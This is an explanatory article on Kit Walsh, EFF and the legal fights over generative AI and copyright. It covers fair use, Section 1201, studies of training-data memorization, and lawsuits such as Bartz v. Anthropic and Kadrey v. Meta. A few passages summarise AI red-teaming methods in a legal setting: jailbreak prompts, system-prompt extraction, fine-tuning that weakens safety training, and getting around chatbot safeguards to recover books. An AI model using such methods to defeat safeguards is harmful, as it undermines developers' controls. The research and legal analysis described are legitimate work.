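# Kit Walsh on generative AI, copyright and regulation

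## Kit Walsh's work and the copyright rules at issue

Kit Walsh is a lawyer and the Director of AI and Access-to-Knowledge Legal Projects at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US non-profit that campaigns and litigates for digital civil liberties. Part of her work concerns a dispute between technology companies and many artists, publishers and record labels over what copyright law lets AI developers do with other people's work. A generative AI model produces text, images or sound after learning patterns from a training set, which may hold millions of books, pictures or songs. Developers have often assembled these sets without asking the owners. Walsh argues that training models this way is usually lawful and that new copyright controls would hurt the artists who hope to gain from them. She wants rules on AI to target harmful uses and keep open tools available.

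Walsh took a degree in neuroscience at MIT, where she studied brain-computer interfaces and, according to EFF's *Kit Walsh*, "designed cyborgs and artificial bacteria". She then earned a law degree from Harvard. She litigated patent, trademark and copyright cases at a private firm, which an older biography, Truthout's *Kit Walsh*, identifies as Wolf, Greenfield & Sacks. Before joining EFF, she also led the civil liberties and patent work of the Cyberlaw Clinic, part of Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society. She has been at EFF for more than ten years, and AI is only one of her subjects there. In January 2026, Techdirt ran her piece about copyright and the players who modify EverQuest, a long-running online game.

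Many descriptions of Walsh still use her earlier EFF title, senior staff attorney, but she has signed as director since at least October 2023. The main text on AI and copyright in her own name is a 2023 essay. In October 2023 she also signed EFF's filing with the US Copyright Office, which gives the organization's position. She has discussed AI on EFF's podcast and on an Open Source Initiative panel. Her colleagues wrote EFF's other pieces on the subject, and by 2026 EFF's *Staff* page named Tori Noble, a staff attorney, as the lead on its AI and copyright work. A recent EFF brief on training data is therefore evidence of EFF's views, and only indirectly of Walsh's.

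### The basic rules

Copyright protects an author's expression but not the ideas behind it, a rule lawyers call the idea/expression distinction. In a hypothetical novel about a lighthouse keeper who hides a deserter from her brother, an army officer, copyright would cover the author's sentences and, up to a point, the detailed development of scenes and characters. It would not cover the premise, any historical facts in the book, or the clipped prose style, so anyone else could publish a novel with the same premise.

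The author also controls derivative works, meaning new works based on the existing one. A studio needs her permission to film the novel, and a publisher needs it to release a Polish translation, even though the translation will share hardly a word with the original.

Now suppose a rival novelist follows the book scene by scene but changes the names. Few sentences match, so a court has to decide whether the rival copied at all and, if so, whether the two books have substantial similarity, meaning that the second takes enough protected expression from the first to infringe. Storms, lamps and lonely evenings are standard in lighthouse stories, so they count for little. If the second writer arrived at the same scenes independently, there is no infringement, however close the match.

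Fair use makes some copying lawful without permission, and a judge decides whether it applies by weighing four factors together. Suppose a critic prints two paragraphs of a novel in a hostile review. The first factor, the purpose of the use, favors the critic because commenting on a book is a different purpose from telling its story. Courts call a use with a new purpose or character transformative. The second, the nature of the work, favors the novelist because fiction gets stronger protection than factual works such as tide tables. The third, the amount taken, favors the critic because two paragraphs are a small part of a novel. The fourth is the effect on the market. If the review persuades thousands of people not to buy the novel, that loss doesn't count, because nobody reads the review in place of the book. Sales lost to a pirated edition do count, because people read it instead of buying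 the original. How far market harm extends beyond such direct substitution is now one of the main disputes over AI.

Losing an infringement suit can also be expensive. A US copyright owner who registered the work in time can ask for statutory damages without proving any financial loss. The court usually sets these between $750 and $30,000 per work, but can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A large company could easily pay that for one novel. For a training set containing 100,000 registered novels, the total would be between $75 million and $15 billion, so a developer with a fairly good fair use defence may still be afraid to test it in court.

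### Section 1201 and Green v. Department of Justice

Those rules mostly concern copying, but Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998, concerns access. It forbids people to bypass a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film disc, and separately forbids them to supply others with the means to do so. Software is a copyrighted work too, so the ban also applies to the software in cars, medical devices and kitchen equipment. A person can violate the ban without infringing anyone's copyright. The ban connects Walsh's field to independent research, because a researcher studying how a locked program behaves may have to bypass the lock first.

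Congress foresaw some of this and allowed for temporary exemptions. Every three years the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, takes petitions for exemptions and makes recommendations to the Librarian of Congress, who issues the rule. Petitioners have to show that the ban is hindering lawful uses of a particular class of works, or probably will within three years. The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions. By the ninth, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register was recommending more than two dozen, including ones for vehicle repair and good-faith security research. An exemption covers only the act of bypassing a lock, not the distribution of tools for doing so.

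EFF thinks the whole arrangement is unconstitutional. In July 2016, EFF and the law firm Wilson Sonsini sued the government on behalf of two people. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wanted to publish a book on security research that included code. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an inventor, wanted to publish code that would let people read and adapt encrypted video streams. In an EFF statement on the first appeal, Walsh, then a senior staff attorney, said that Section 1201 "creates a censorship regime under the guise of copyright law".

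In June 2019 a federal judge let Green and Huang pursue claims about their own projects but dismissed their challenge to the law as a whole, according to the timeline in Law360's *GREEN et al v. U.S. DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE, et al*. The judge also refused to block enforcement while the case went on, and EFF appealed. The appeals court in Washington ruled against both men in December 2022. Government lawyers had said they would not prosecute Green for his book, so the court found that he no longer faced a credible threat of prosecution. Huang lost because the court found that the ban is neutral about the content of speech and so has to pass only a milder constitutional test. EFF took some comfort from how much the court had left undecided.

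The plaintiffs dropped the rest of their suit in March 2023 so they could appeal on the larger question. In a November 2023 brief, EFF and its co-counsel argued that Section 1201 mostly burdens legitimate speech, and that the exemption process is in effect a licensing system in which officials decide who may speak without clear standards. The appeals court rejected both arguments on August 2, 2024. Chauvet and Nashin (2024) explain in *DC Circuit Rejects First Amendment Challenge to the DMCA* that the court held that the law regulates conduct and that the Librarian's power to grant exemptions does not violate the First Amendment. The Association of American Publishers, which welcomes the law, highlighted the judges' comparison with trespass, in which a ban on entering someone's property does not restrict expression even if the intruder meant to write about what was inside. Unlike the narrow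 loss in 2022, this ruling rejected the core of EFF's theory, and it left petitioning every three years as the ordinary way for a researcher to get relief unless Congress changes the law.

### The 2024 request to exempt AI research

One such petition was already pending from Jonathan Weiss, who had asked in 2023 for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models solely to study their biases. The existing exemption for security research plainly covers someone looking for a flaw that a thief could use, but it is much less clear whether it covers someone testing a chatbot for racial discrimination.

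Weiss did not appear at the hearing, and others argued for the request. The security company HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy filed in support, as did a group of academics that included Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre. They widened the request from bias to "trustworthiness", which covers discrimination, infringing or sexual output and other harms outside ordinary security. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters on the value of the research. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, backed an exemption. An app developers' association, the bodies that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption, and a coalition of copyright owners opposed it.

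The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusal in October 2024, and IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported the final decision a week later. Perlmutter accepted that the research was valuable and found that, if it involved any infringement, which was unclear, all four fair use factors would favour the researchers. But the petition failed because Section 1201 was not the cause of the researchers' difficulties. Those came from companies that run their models as online services and can suspend anyone who breaks the terms of use, and an exemption from Section 1201 would not prevent the suspensions.

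She went on to consider the testing techniques that the researchers had described, and concluded that Section 1201 probably does not reach them:

- Opening a new account after a ban, and logging in with valid credentials. Most district courts that have looked at this hold that using a valid password without permission is not circumvention. Breaking into the login system would be.
- Working around rate limits, the caps on how many requests a user may send in a given time. These caps do not control access to a work in the sense of the statute, and a researcher who slows down to stay within them is closer to complying than to breaking in.
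- Adversarial or "jailbreak" prompts, worded to draw out answers that the developer trained the model to refuse. A nearly endless variety of prompts passes the safeguards anyway, and nothing in the record showed that the system processes these ones differently.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen dataset and can weaken a model's safety training. It can do so by accident, which makes it hard to describe that training as a lock.

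This is useful to researchers, but it is not a guarantee. Perlmutter was judging a record that she called thin in places, and her view does not protect anyone from a suspended account or a claim for breach of contract. NTIA also disagreed with her on one point. Some developers place hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's input and train the model not to reveal them. NTIA believes that a researcher who extracts those instructions with a jailbreak prompt does circumvent an access control. Because this is a common test, the disagreement between the two federal agencies would matter to a cautious university lawyer.

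They also disagreed about the evidence of harm. The supporters said that fear of Section 1201 was discouraging research, and NTIA believed them. It added that breaking a user agreement may carry a lighter penalty than violating the statute, so removing the statutory risk would help even if the contract risk remained. Perlmutter wanted at least one example of a project abandoned because of the law, and got none. One research team had cut short its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because Baidu kept suspending accounts, but the team did not mention legal fears. Midjourney, an image generator, repeatedly banned Reid Southen, who was documenting how closely its pictures matched existing films. He opened more accounts and lost those and his subscription fees, but still finished the project.

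Her demand was hard to meet because abandoned research leaves few traces. But she had the stronger argument on causation, and some of her best evidence came from the researchers' side. In one paper, several of the academics conceded that legal protection would not prevent account suspensions. They also observed that independent testing concentrates on Meta's open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because people can test them on their own machines without risking an account. This is decent evidence for Walsh's view that open models matter to outside scrutiny, but much weaker evidence that copyright law is the main obstacle.

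Neither Walsh nor EFF appears in the Register's 34-page discussion of the request, whether as petitioner, commenter or witness. The Register does not list every signatory of the academics' joint comment, but no known record shows that Walsh or EFF took part. The credit for the campaign belongs to Weiss and the groups that backed him.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* gives the timetable for the next round, which is under way. The Office proposed ten classes of new or expanded exemptions on October 28, 2026. Supporters have until December 7 to file their evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. The overview does not list the ten classes, so it is unclear whether they include AI trustworthiness research. The security research exemption is up for renewal, and the Register intends to renew every existing exemption except the one for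 medical device repair, which faces opposition and will go through the full process. In 2024 NTIA asked the Register, as a fallback, to read the security exemption as already covering some AI trustworthiness work. She declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand it.

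## Her legal argument that training is fair use

Walsh (2023) published her main argument about copyright and AI in *How We Think About Copyright and AI Art*, which EFF posted on April 3, 2023, soon after two lawsuits against Stability AI, the startup that created the image generator Stable Diffusion. In January three visual artists had filed a class action, calling the software a "complex collage tool" containing compressed copies of its training images, as Understanding AI reported in *Copyright lawsuits pose a serious threat to generative AI*. In February the photo agency Getty Images sued too, alleging that Stability AI had copied more than 12 million of its photographs. Walsh answered both suits by dividing the process into three steps and considering how the law applies to each.

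To train a model, a developer first scrapes images from the web, making a complete copy of each. Walsh thinks this is very likely fair use because the copying is an intermediate step towards new, noninfringing images, and the right to make those images would be of little use if the law forbade the steps towards them. She also argues that the copying is analytical, like the copying search engines do to build an index. The argument about intermediate copying assumes that the new images don't infringe, so it depends on what the model later produces.

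Next, the system analyses the images and stores information about how arrangements of pixels go with the words in their captions. The artists claimed that the resulting model was itself a derivative work of the training images. Walsh gave three reasons to doubt this. A derivative work infringes only if it is substantially similar to the original, and she pointed out that a ten-line summary of a 15,000-line epic is not. Much of what the model stores is also free for anyone to use, including conventions, such as wavy lines to show shaking, and facts, such as a cat's four legs. And the model may take too little protected expression from any one image to count, which lawyers call *de minimis*. If a court rejected all three, Walsh would argue fair use, because the model consists of original analysis of the images and people use it to make new works.

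Walsh turned last to output, noting that neither complaint showed a generated picture that was substantially similar to a training image. Getty could point only to its watermark, which appeared in some outputs. But she accepted that a diffusion model, which makes pictures by gradually removing noise, can in rare cases come close to reproducing a training image. She wrote that the owner of that image would probably have the strongest case against an image generator. She thinks that if a user steers the system towards a copy with a series of prompts, the user is liable, not the toolmaker.

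### EFF's answers to the Copyright Office

*Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2023), which Walsh signed that October, extends this argument to generative AI in general. EFF told the Copyright Office that training is likely to be fair use in most circumstances. It also argued that because training picks out what many works have in common, it picks out the elements least likely to be original, such as limes being green, trees having trunks, and some plot twists being formulaic.

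That is right about limes but less convincing about Bart Simpson, because a model can learn protected expression from repetition as well as facts. Bart also appears in many pictures, and Understanding AI found that Stable Diffusion drew him, Batman and Superman well enough to risk infringement. A picture of a protected character may infringe even if it matches no existing image.

The Office asked whether the test for market harm should be competition with one particular work, everything by the same author, or the whole class of works. EFF replied in one sentence that the statute concerns the market for "the copyrighted work". On that reading, an illustrator could claim market harm if a generator produced near-copies of her fox drawing, but not if it flooded the market with other fox drawings. EFF quoted the statute accurately but didn't explain why those other drawings could never lower the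 value of hers. At least one federal judge has since taken seriously the possibility that they could.

EFF also said the volume of training material does not affect the analysis. It said courts should not normally penalise researchers who share their results with everyone because companies later find those results valuable. It thought tracing an output to a particular work is generally impossible, because a single work is not a pattern. The exception is an image that occurs many times in the training set, which a model may treat as a pattern and reproduce. EFF called such memorization a bug that developers have reason to avoid, and it recommended no change to the substantial similarity test.

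EFF said that developers should rarely face secondary liability, and cited *Sony v. Universal* (1984), in which the Supreme Court protected the maker of a home video recorder because the machine had substantial lawful uses. EFF thinks a user who deliberately gets a model to produce a copy should be liable, but a user who gets one by accident should not. The only liability left for accidental copies would be the developer's direct liability, and EFF did not say whether it would accept that. What Walsh wrote in her essay about the owner of a reproduced image suggests that she might.

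### Google v. Oracle and Warhol

The Copyright Office had asked how two Supreme Court rulings apply to the purpose of training, which falls under the first fair use factor. EFF discussed only one of them, *Google v. Oracle* (2021). The Court held that it was fair use for Google to copy about 11,500 lines of code from the Java programming platform so that programmers could write Android apps with familiar commands. Walsh reads the case as favouring uses that help other people create new works. A model does that too, since its users decide what to make with it.

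The other ruling, *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, came out in May 2023, six weeks after Walsh's essay. Andy Warhol had made a portrait of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine. The Court held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith because her photograph and the portrait served much the same purpose, illustrating a magazine story about Prince, and the license was commercial. Warhol's new style and meaning did not outweigh this.

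The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, built its December 2023 reply on this ruling and quoted EFF's filing as an example of what it considered a mistake. EFF had said that training copies works for a purpose different from the works' own. The Alliance answered that courts look at the ultimate purpose of a use, not at an intermediate step. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft*, where a search engine shrank photographs into thumbnails, the court considered the purpose of the thumbnails rather than of the shrinking. Thumbnails helped people find the originals, whereas an image generator gives them a different picture to use. The Alliance also stressed that developers copy entire works, and that under the third factor courts compare the amount taken with the original work, not with the size of the model.

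The Alliance is right that courts look past the technical step, and Walsh's own argument depends on this, because she justifies the copying by what it leads to. She and the Alliance disagree about how to describe the result. The Alliance applied a phrase from *Kelly*, "to inform and to engage the viewer in an aesthetic experience", to both the training images and the generated ones. That phrase is so general that it would give almost every painting the same purpose.

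Walsh can also point to *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which a games company copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The court found the copying to be fair use even though those games competed with Sega's. By the Alliance's own account, the court in *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* allowed whole works to be copied because this was necessary to make a library searchable.

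But *Google* and *Sega* both involved functional code, which gets weaker protection than art, and compatibility, which gave a specific reason to copy. *Warhol* makes having such a reason more important, and the Alliance says image developers lack one because they could license their material. I think Walsh's first-factor argument is weaker after *Warhol* than when she wrote the essay, but still good, because the disputed portrait plainly used Goldsmith's photograph, while most generated images contain no recognizable training image. The first US rulings on language models have found that training can be fair use, with limits.

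### Four gigabytes and five billion images

How often a model reproduces its training images therefore matters to every step of her case. Walsh supported her answer with a calculation. She wrote that the Stable Diffusion model holds four gigabytes of observations about more than five billion images, which works out to less than 0.8 bytes per image. Even a tiny image file takes thousands of bytes, so the model cannot be storing all of its training images, and the artists' claim that it holds compressed copies is wrong as a general description.

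Walsh's figure of five billion images may be too high. The study discussed below puts the training set at 160 million images, which would raise the average to 25 bytes per image, still far too little to store them all.

An average doesn't show how much of any particular image the model stores, though. Suppose the model used 100,000 bytes to store each of 100 pictures. Those pictures would take up ten megabytes, a quarter of one percent of the file, and the average for all the others would still round to 0.8 bytes. Walsh recognized this, claiming only that the model could not hold *all* the images and explicitly setting aside whether it held any.

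### "Less than one in a million"

Walsh cited privacy research to show that copies are rare. She said the chance of a training image reappearing in an output, even from a prompt designed to produce it, was "literally less than one in a million". Her source was probably *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, by Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023). They selected the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set, because duplicates are much more likely to be memorized, and used the captions as prompts. They generated 500 pictures for each caption, 175 million in all. When at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they treated the result as a likely memorized image and compared it with the original. They confirmed 94 images using a strict numerical measure. Including near-copies they identified by eye, they reported a total of 109, although the numbers in the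 paper add up to 107.

The rate depends heavily on the denominator:

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted images, out of the whole training set | 109 ÷ 160 million | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Extracted images, per picture generated | 109 ÷ 175 million | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Near-copies, per picture generated | at least 1,090 ÷ 175 million | at least 1 in 160,000 |
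| Extracted images, out of those targeted | 109 ÷ 350,000 | 1 in 3,200 |

Walsh's figure fits either of the top two rows, but her wording, "a prompt specifically designed to do just that", most naturally describes the rate in the bottom row, about 0.03%. Understanding AI also counted it that way. The top two rows don't fit her wording because the researchers never aimed a prompt at most of the 160 million images, and because dividing by the number of generated pictures counts each extracted image once, even though the model generated it at least ten times if it met their cut-off. Nasr and colleagues use the phrase "one in a million", but for the tiny share of the training set that even a heavily duplicated image makes up.

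The 0.03% figure would be much too high for an ordinary image, because the researchers tested the images most likely to be copied. When they tried the 10,000 most unusual images in the training set, they extracted none of them from Stable Diffusion. So Walsh was right that copying was rare in this model and that it resulted mainly from duplicates in the training set.

Her conclusion that at most "a handful" of owners might have a claim is harder to defend. About 35% of the extracted images carried an explicit restrictive copyright notice, and most of the others may have had some protection. *Finding DoRI* (2025) uses a larger list of 500 memorized prompts for the same version of the model. Understanding AI also cites a study that found matches for 1.88% of captions using a much looser test of similarity, though it is unclear how many of those matches would infringe.

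Other models can behave differently. Nasr and colleagues tested Imagen, a larger Google model, and extracted 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images in its training set. They also extracted three of 500 unusual images that each appeared there only once, which conflicts with EFF's suggestion that memorization needs many duplicates. A user can also get a copy without trying to. Stable Diffusion produced a near-identical copy of one photograph of Ann Graham Lotz, an evangelist's daughter, when prompted with only her name.

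There is less evidence on newer image models, but it mostly supports Walsh's point that removing duplicates reduces the risk. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports that exact memorization is much rarer in newer models whose developers removed duplicates from the training data. It still studies "template" memorization in one of them, where the model repeats a picture's composition but changes some details. *Finding DoRI* reports that Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public list of memorized prompts, so comparable studies of other models were not yet possible.

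Walsh cautioned that the statistical standards in this research are not legal standards. Carlini (2025), a co-author of the 2023 study, makes a similar complaint in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*. He says lawyers cite his work as proof both that models infringe and that they don't.

### Whole books from language models

Walsh's essay was about pictures, but EFF's filing also covered text, where later measurements are less favorable to her argument. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books. Most of the models had memorized very little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had memorized only about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from a collection of nearly 200,000 books. Yet it had memorized almost all of *1984*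 and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and from a few opening words it generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book. Every model had memorized less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, whose author was suing Meta.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books, but these have not always worked. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four chatbots in August and September 2025 and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Their best runs on one *Harry Potter* book recovered 95.8% of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini or Grok. Most of their runs on other books recovered 10% or less. All four models are now old, so these figures may not describe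 current products.

Another 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, put the share at up to 85–90% of a book after the models were trained further. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, explains why that number is not valid evidence. The figure includes matches as short as five words, when the usual minimum is about 37, and the prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages the researchers were looking for. In 24 of the 243 results, the reported coverage was 20–51% even though no single output matched its passage for more than 20 words. Cooper co-wrote both book studies above and so is not neutral, but the objection is sound. It does not undermine the paper's genuine long matches.

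Walsh's arithmetic also applies to text, with the same limit. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that holds for a model with 70 billion parameters, far larger than any they tested, the model could store about 31 gigabytes. That is much less than its training data, but enough for more than 60,000 books the length of the first *Harry Potter*.

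Her claim that memorization is rare holds for language models only as an average. The "one in a million" figure has no equivalent for a famous novel, and it can't be assumed that only a handful of authors are affected. Her explanation that duplication causes memorization holds in part, since models trained by different companies tend to memorize the same widely quoted passages. But developers' choices also matter. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 49% of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, and only 4–6% from two rival models of similar size. Newer Llama models also memorized more than older ones, so the incentive to avoid memorization that EFF described was evidently not enough to prevent it at Meta.

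The heavily memorized books are the biggest problem for her view that a model is not a derivative work. A model that can reproduce a novel is not comparable to a ten-line summary of an epic, and the expression copied is not *de minimis*. Cooper and colleagues conclude that some models may be derivative works of some books, which is a far narrower claim than the artists' claim about every training image.

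Even then, memorizing a book does not automatically harm its market. Cooper treats market substitution as a separate question, because a copy has to be complete and convenient enough to replace a purchase. The run that recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter* cost about $120. The Gemini run cost $2.44 but missed nearly a quarter of the book, and there are easier ways to pirate a copy.

Her fallback argument, fair use, is strongest when a company keeps the model on its own servers and the outputs do not infringe. It is weaker for open models, because a developer who releases a model for download may also be distributing the books inside it. Walsh especially wants to protect open models, and EFF had argued in its filing that openness makes a model more likely to have lawful uses. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly than closed ones. They suggest that lawmakers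 might protect models from being declared unlawful copies, though perhaps not when the developer made choices known to increase memorization, such as deliberately duplicating particular books.

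## How courts and the Copyright Office have answered

The artists' claim that Stable Diffusion is itself an infringing copy has lasted longer than Walsh's essay suggested it would. Judge William Orrick, who is hearing the class action in San Francisco, dismissed most of the first complaint in October 2023 but kept one artist's claim over the copying of her images for training. Much like Walsh, he doubted that the artists could call every output a derivative work without showing that any output resembled their own pictures. The artists then amended the complaint, adding research on memorization and a remark by Stability AI's chief executive at the time that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them.

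In August 2024 Orrick let the claim about the model go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they would amount to infringement, so Orrick did not find that the model contains copies. The artists still have to prove the facts they allege, and no decision on the merits appears to have followed.

Getty dropped its main copyright claims during a trial in London. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs. Getty won only a limited trademark claim over its watermarks. By then it had moved its American suit to California.

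A week later a court in Munich reached the opposite result on song lyrics. It held that OpenAI's models contained copies of nine German songs, because simple prompts reproduced much of their lyrics. The two courts applied different laws and also had different evidence. Walsh's view that a model is not a copy of its whole training set is compatible with both rulings, but it is less helpful to a developer whose model can reproduce a particular work.

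### Bartz v. Anthropic and the pirated books

Three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites and kept them in a permanent library whether or not it planned to train on them. It had later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

Judge William Alsup considered each use separately in June 2025. He held that training was fair use and highly transformative, because the model learned from the books to produce something different. The authors hadn't alleged that Claude gave any user a copy of their work, and Alsup said the case would be different if they had. He also held that scanning the purchased books was fair use but keeping the pirated ones was not. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) welcomed this split as nuanced. On market harm, he compared the authors' fear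 of competing books to a complaint that schools teach children to write well.

The class covered about 480,000 books, so a jury could have awarded between about $360 million and $72 billion for the pirated library. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, and the court approved the deal in July 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. The money compensates authors for the piracy and does not license future training. The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's view of training.

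Walsh's three steps begin with scraping images from the open web, so they don't cover the use of pirated copies, the issue that has cost a developer the most. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) addressed that issue in a brief of August 27, 2026, filed jointly with Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, to support Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML. Authors are suing the two companies for training on Books3, a collection of pirated books that other people had compiled. Corynne McSherry signed the brief, with Tori Noble as co-counsel, and Walsh's name is not on it.

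The authors in that case argue that training cannot be fair use unless the developer acquired every copy lawfully. EFF answers that Alsup voiced doubts about pirated sources but expressly declined to decide the case on that basis. It also argues that such a rule would make good faith a condition of fair use again, an idea the Supreme Court treated sceptically in *Google v. Oracle*. In an example EFF borrows from a copyright treatise, a reporter lies to get a politician's private papers, and the public still benefits from what they reveal. EFF adds that the rule would put open datasets at risk, and cites a study in which at least 64% of language models published between 2019 and 2023 used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

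EFF reads Alsup correctly. The example of the reporter is a good argument against making lawful acquisition an absolute requirement. It doesn't fit Anthropic's case well, though, because Anthropic could have bought the books, while nobody was selling the politician's papers. A court could count piracy against a developer without treating it as decisive.

Another argument, about how developers gain access to works, may be harder to answer with fair use. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, claiming, among other things, that it had circumvented technological protections. Under Section 1201, a developer could defeat a claim over training and still be liable for circumventing access controls. EFF's failed challenge to that law in *Green* would then matter to AI companies as well as to security researchers.

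### Kadrey v. Meta and the theory of market dilution

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in a suit by thirteen authors whose books the company had downloaded from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he reasoned that the use was highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, and that they had produced no evidence of it.

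Chhabria considered three kinds of harm. The authors said Llama could reproduce their books, but tests could not extract more than 50 words from any of them. That is consistent with the later finding that Llama models had memorized almost none of *Sandman Slim*, by the lead plaintiff. It also suggests that an author whose book Llama had memorized might have done better. The authors also said they had lost licensing fees. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because a developer owes a fee only if the use is not fair.

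The third kind was market dilution, which he thought could win many future cases. Suppose a developer copies a romance writer's novels, along with many others, to train a model. Users then generate thousands of romances, none similar enough to hers to infringe. Some readers buy those instead, or never find her books among them, and her income falls. Under this theory, the developer's copying has harmed the market for her novels, which counts against fair use under the fourth factor.

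Suppose readers buy 10,000 romances a year, choosing at random from 500 titles. Each title sells 20 copies on average. If 5,000 generated titles join the list and total sales stay the same, the average falls below two. Real readers don't choose at random, so a famous author would lose much less than a beginner. Chhabria similarly suggested that generated books might do little to Agatha Christie's sales but could keep her successor from being noticed.

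He also disagreed with Alsup's comparison to schoolchildren, because one person with a language model can produce a vast number of books with little effort, while a child who learns to write may produce only a few. But the thirteen authors had hardly argued dilution, so Meta won. Chhabria stressed that he had not declared Meta's training lawful in general, and he left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books while downloading them. According to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, the plaintiffs have since asked him for permission to appeal.

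### The Copyright Office's report and EFF's objections

In a pre-publication report in May 2025, the Copyright Office endorsed the market dilution theory, a month before Chhabria did. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes the Office's conclusion that some training may be fair use and some may not. The Office thought noncommercial research was likely to qualify if the model did not reproduce the works. It was much more doubtful that commercial developers would qualify if they copied vast numbers of works to make competing content, especially if they got the works illegally.

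In its report, which does not bind courts, the Office acknowledged that the dilution theory was new, but pointed out that the fourth factor covers a use's effect on both the "potential market" for a work and its "value". It also thought that a workable licensing market should count against fair use, as should the knowing use of pirated works, though neither would settle the question. It accepted that a model's parameters could infringe if they held memorized expression.

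EFF rejects most of this analysis. In its review of 2025, it repeated the comparison with search indexing and said the principle does not change when a statistical model does the reading. It considers the licensing argument circular, as Chhabria did. Its fullest answer to market dilution is in its brief in the Mosaic case, which goes well beyond the one sentence about "the copyrighted work" in the 2023 filing that Walsh signed.

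EFF now argues that competition from dissimilar works should not count, relying on *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015). In that case, an appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of books and show short snippets in search results. A reader might learn a fact from a snippet and not buy the book, but the court held that such a lost sale generally doesn't count, because copyright doesn't protect the fact. EFF applies the same reasoning to genre. If readers leave Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* novels for generated romances that copy none of her protected expression, she loses sales to competition that copyright was never meant to prevent.

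EFF also cites Naomi Novik, who learned her craft by writing fan fiction and later published fantasy novels. Those novels compete with the books she learned from. EFF argues that if that competition counted, it would weigh against fair use for her fan fiction too.

These examples show why Quinn should not be able to sue the people who wrote the new romances, but the dilution argument does not depend on such a suit. Her complaint would be against the developer, which copied her books in full and needs fair use to excuse that copying. The people who wrote the competing romances did not need fair use because they had copied nothing. This is the best argument for dilution, which also fits the word "value" in the statute better than EFF's reading does. The scale of generated writing also makes Novik a weak comparison.

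EFF has the better argument on precedent, though. In *Sega v. Accolade*, the Ninth Circuit excused copying even though it led to competition, and that court's rulings bind the California judges hearing most of these cases. Authors would also have to show that the copying caused their losses. A model trained only on licensed books and books out of copyright might flood the romance market just as badly, in which case the unlicensed copying would have made little difference. Courts can consider what would happen if everyone copied in the same way, so an author need not trace the harm to the copying of her own novel, but she would still need evidence comparing models trained with and without unlicensed books.

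Judge Charles Breyer could be the next to rule on these arguments. PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026) reports that he has moved the hearing from October 30 to December 18, 2026.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first US appeals court to rule on AI training found against the developer of a search tool that doesn't generate anything. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a court opinion. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language questions with passages from about ten million opinions, which anyone may copy.

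To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based their questions on thousands of headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. In February 2025, a trial judge ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 of the headnotes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), with Noble as counsel, filed a brief for itself, library associations and other groups asking the appeals court to reverse the ruling.

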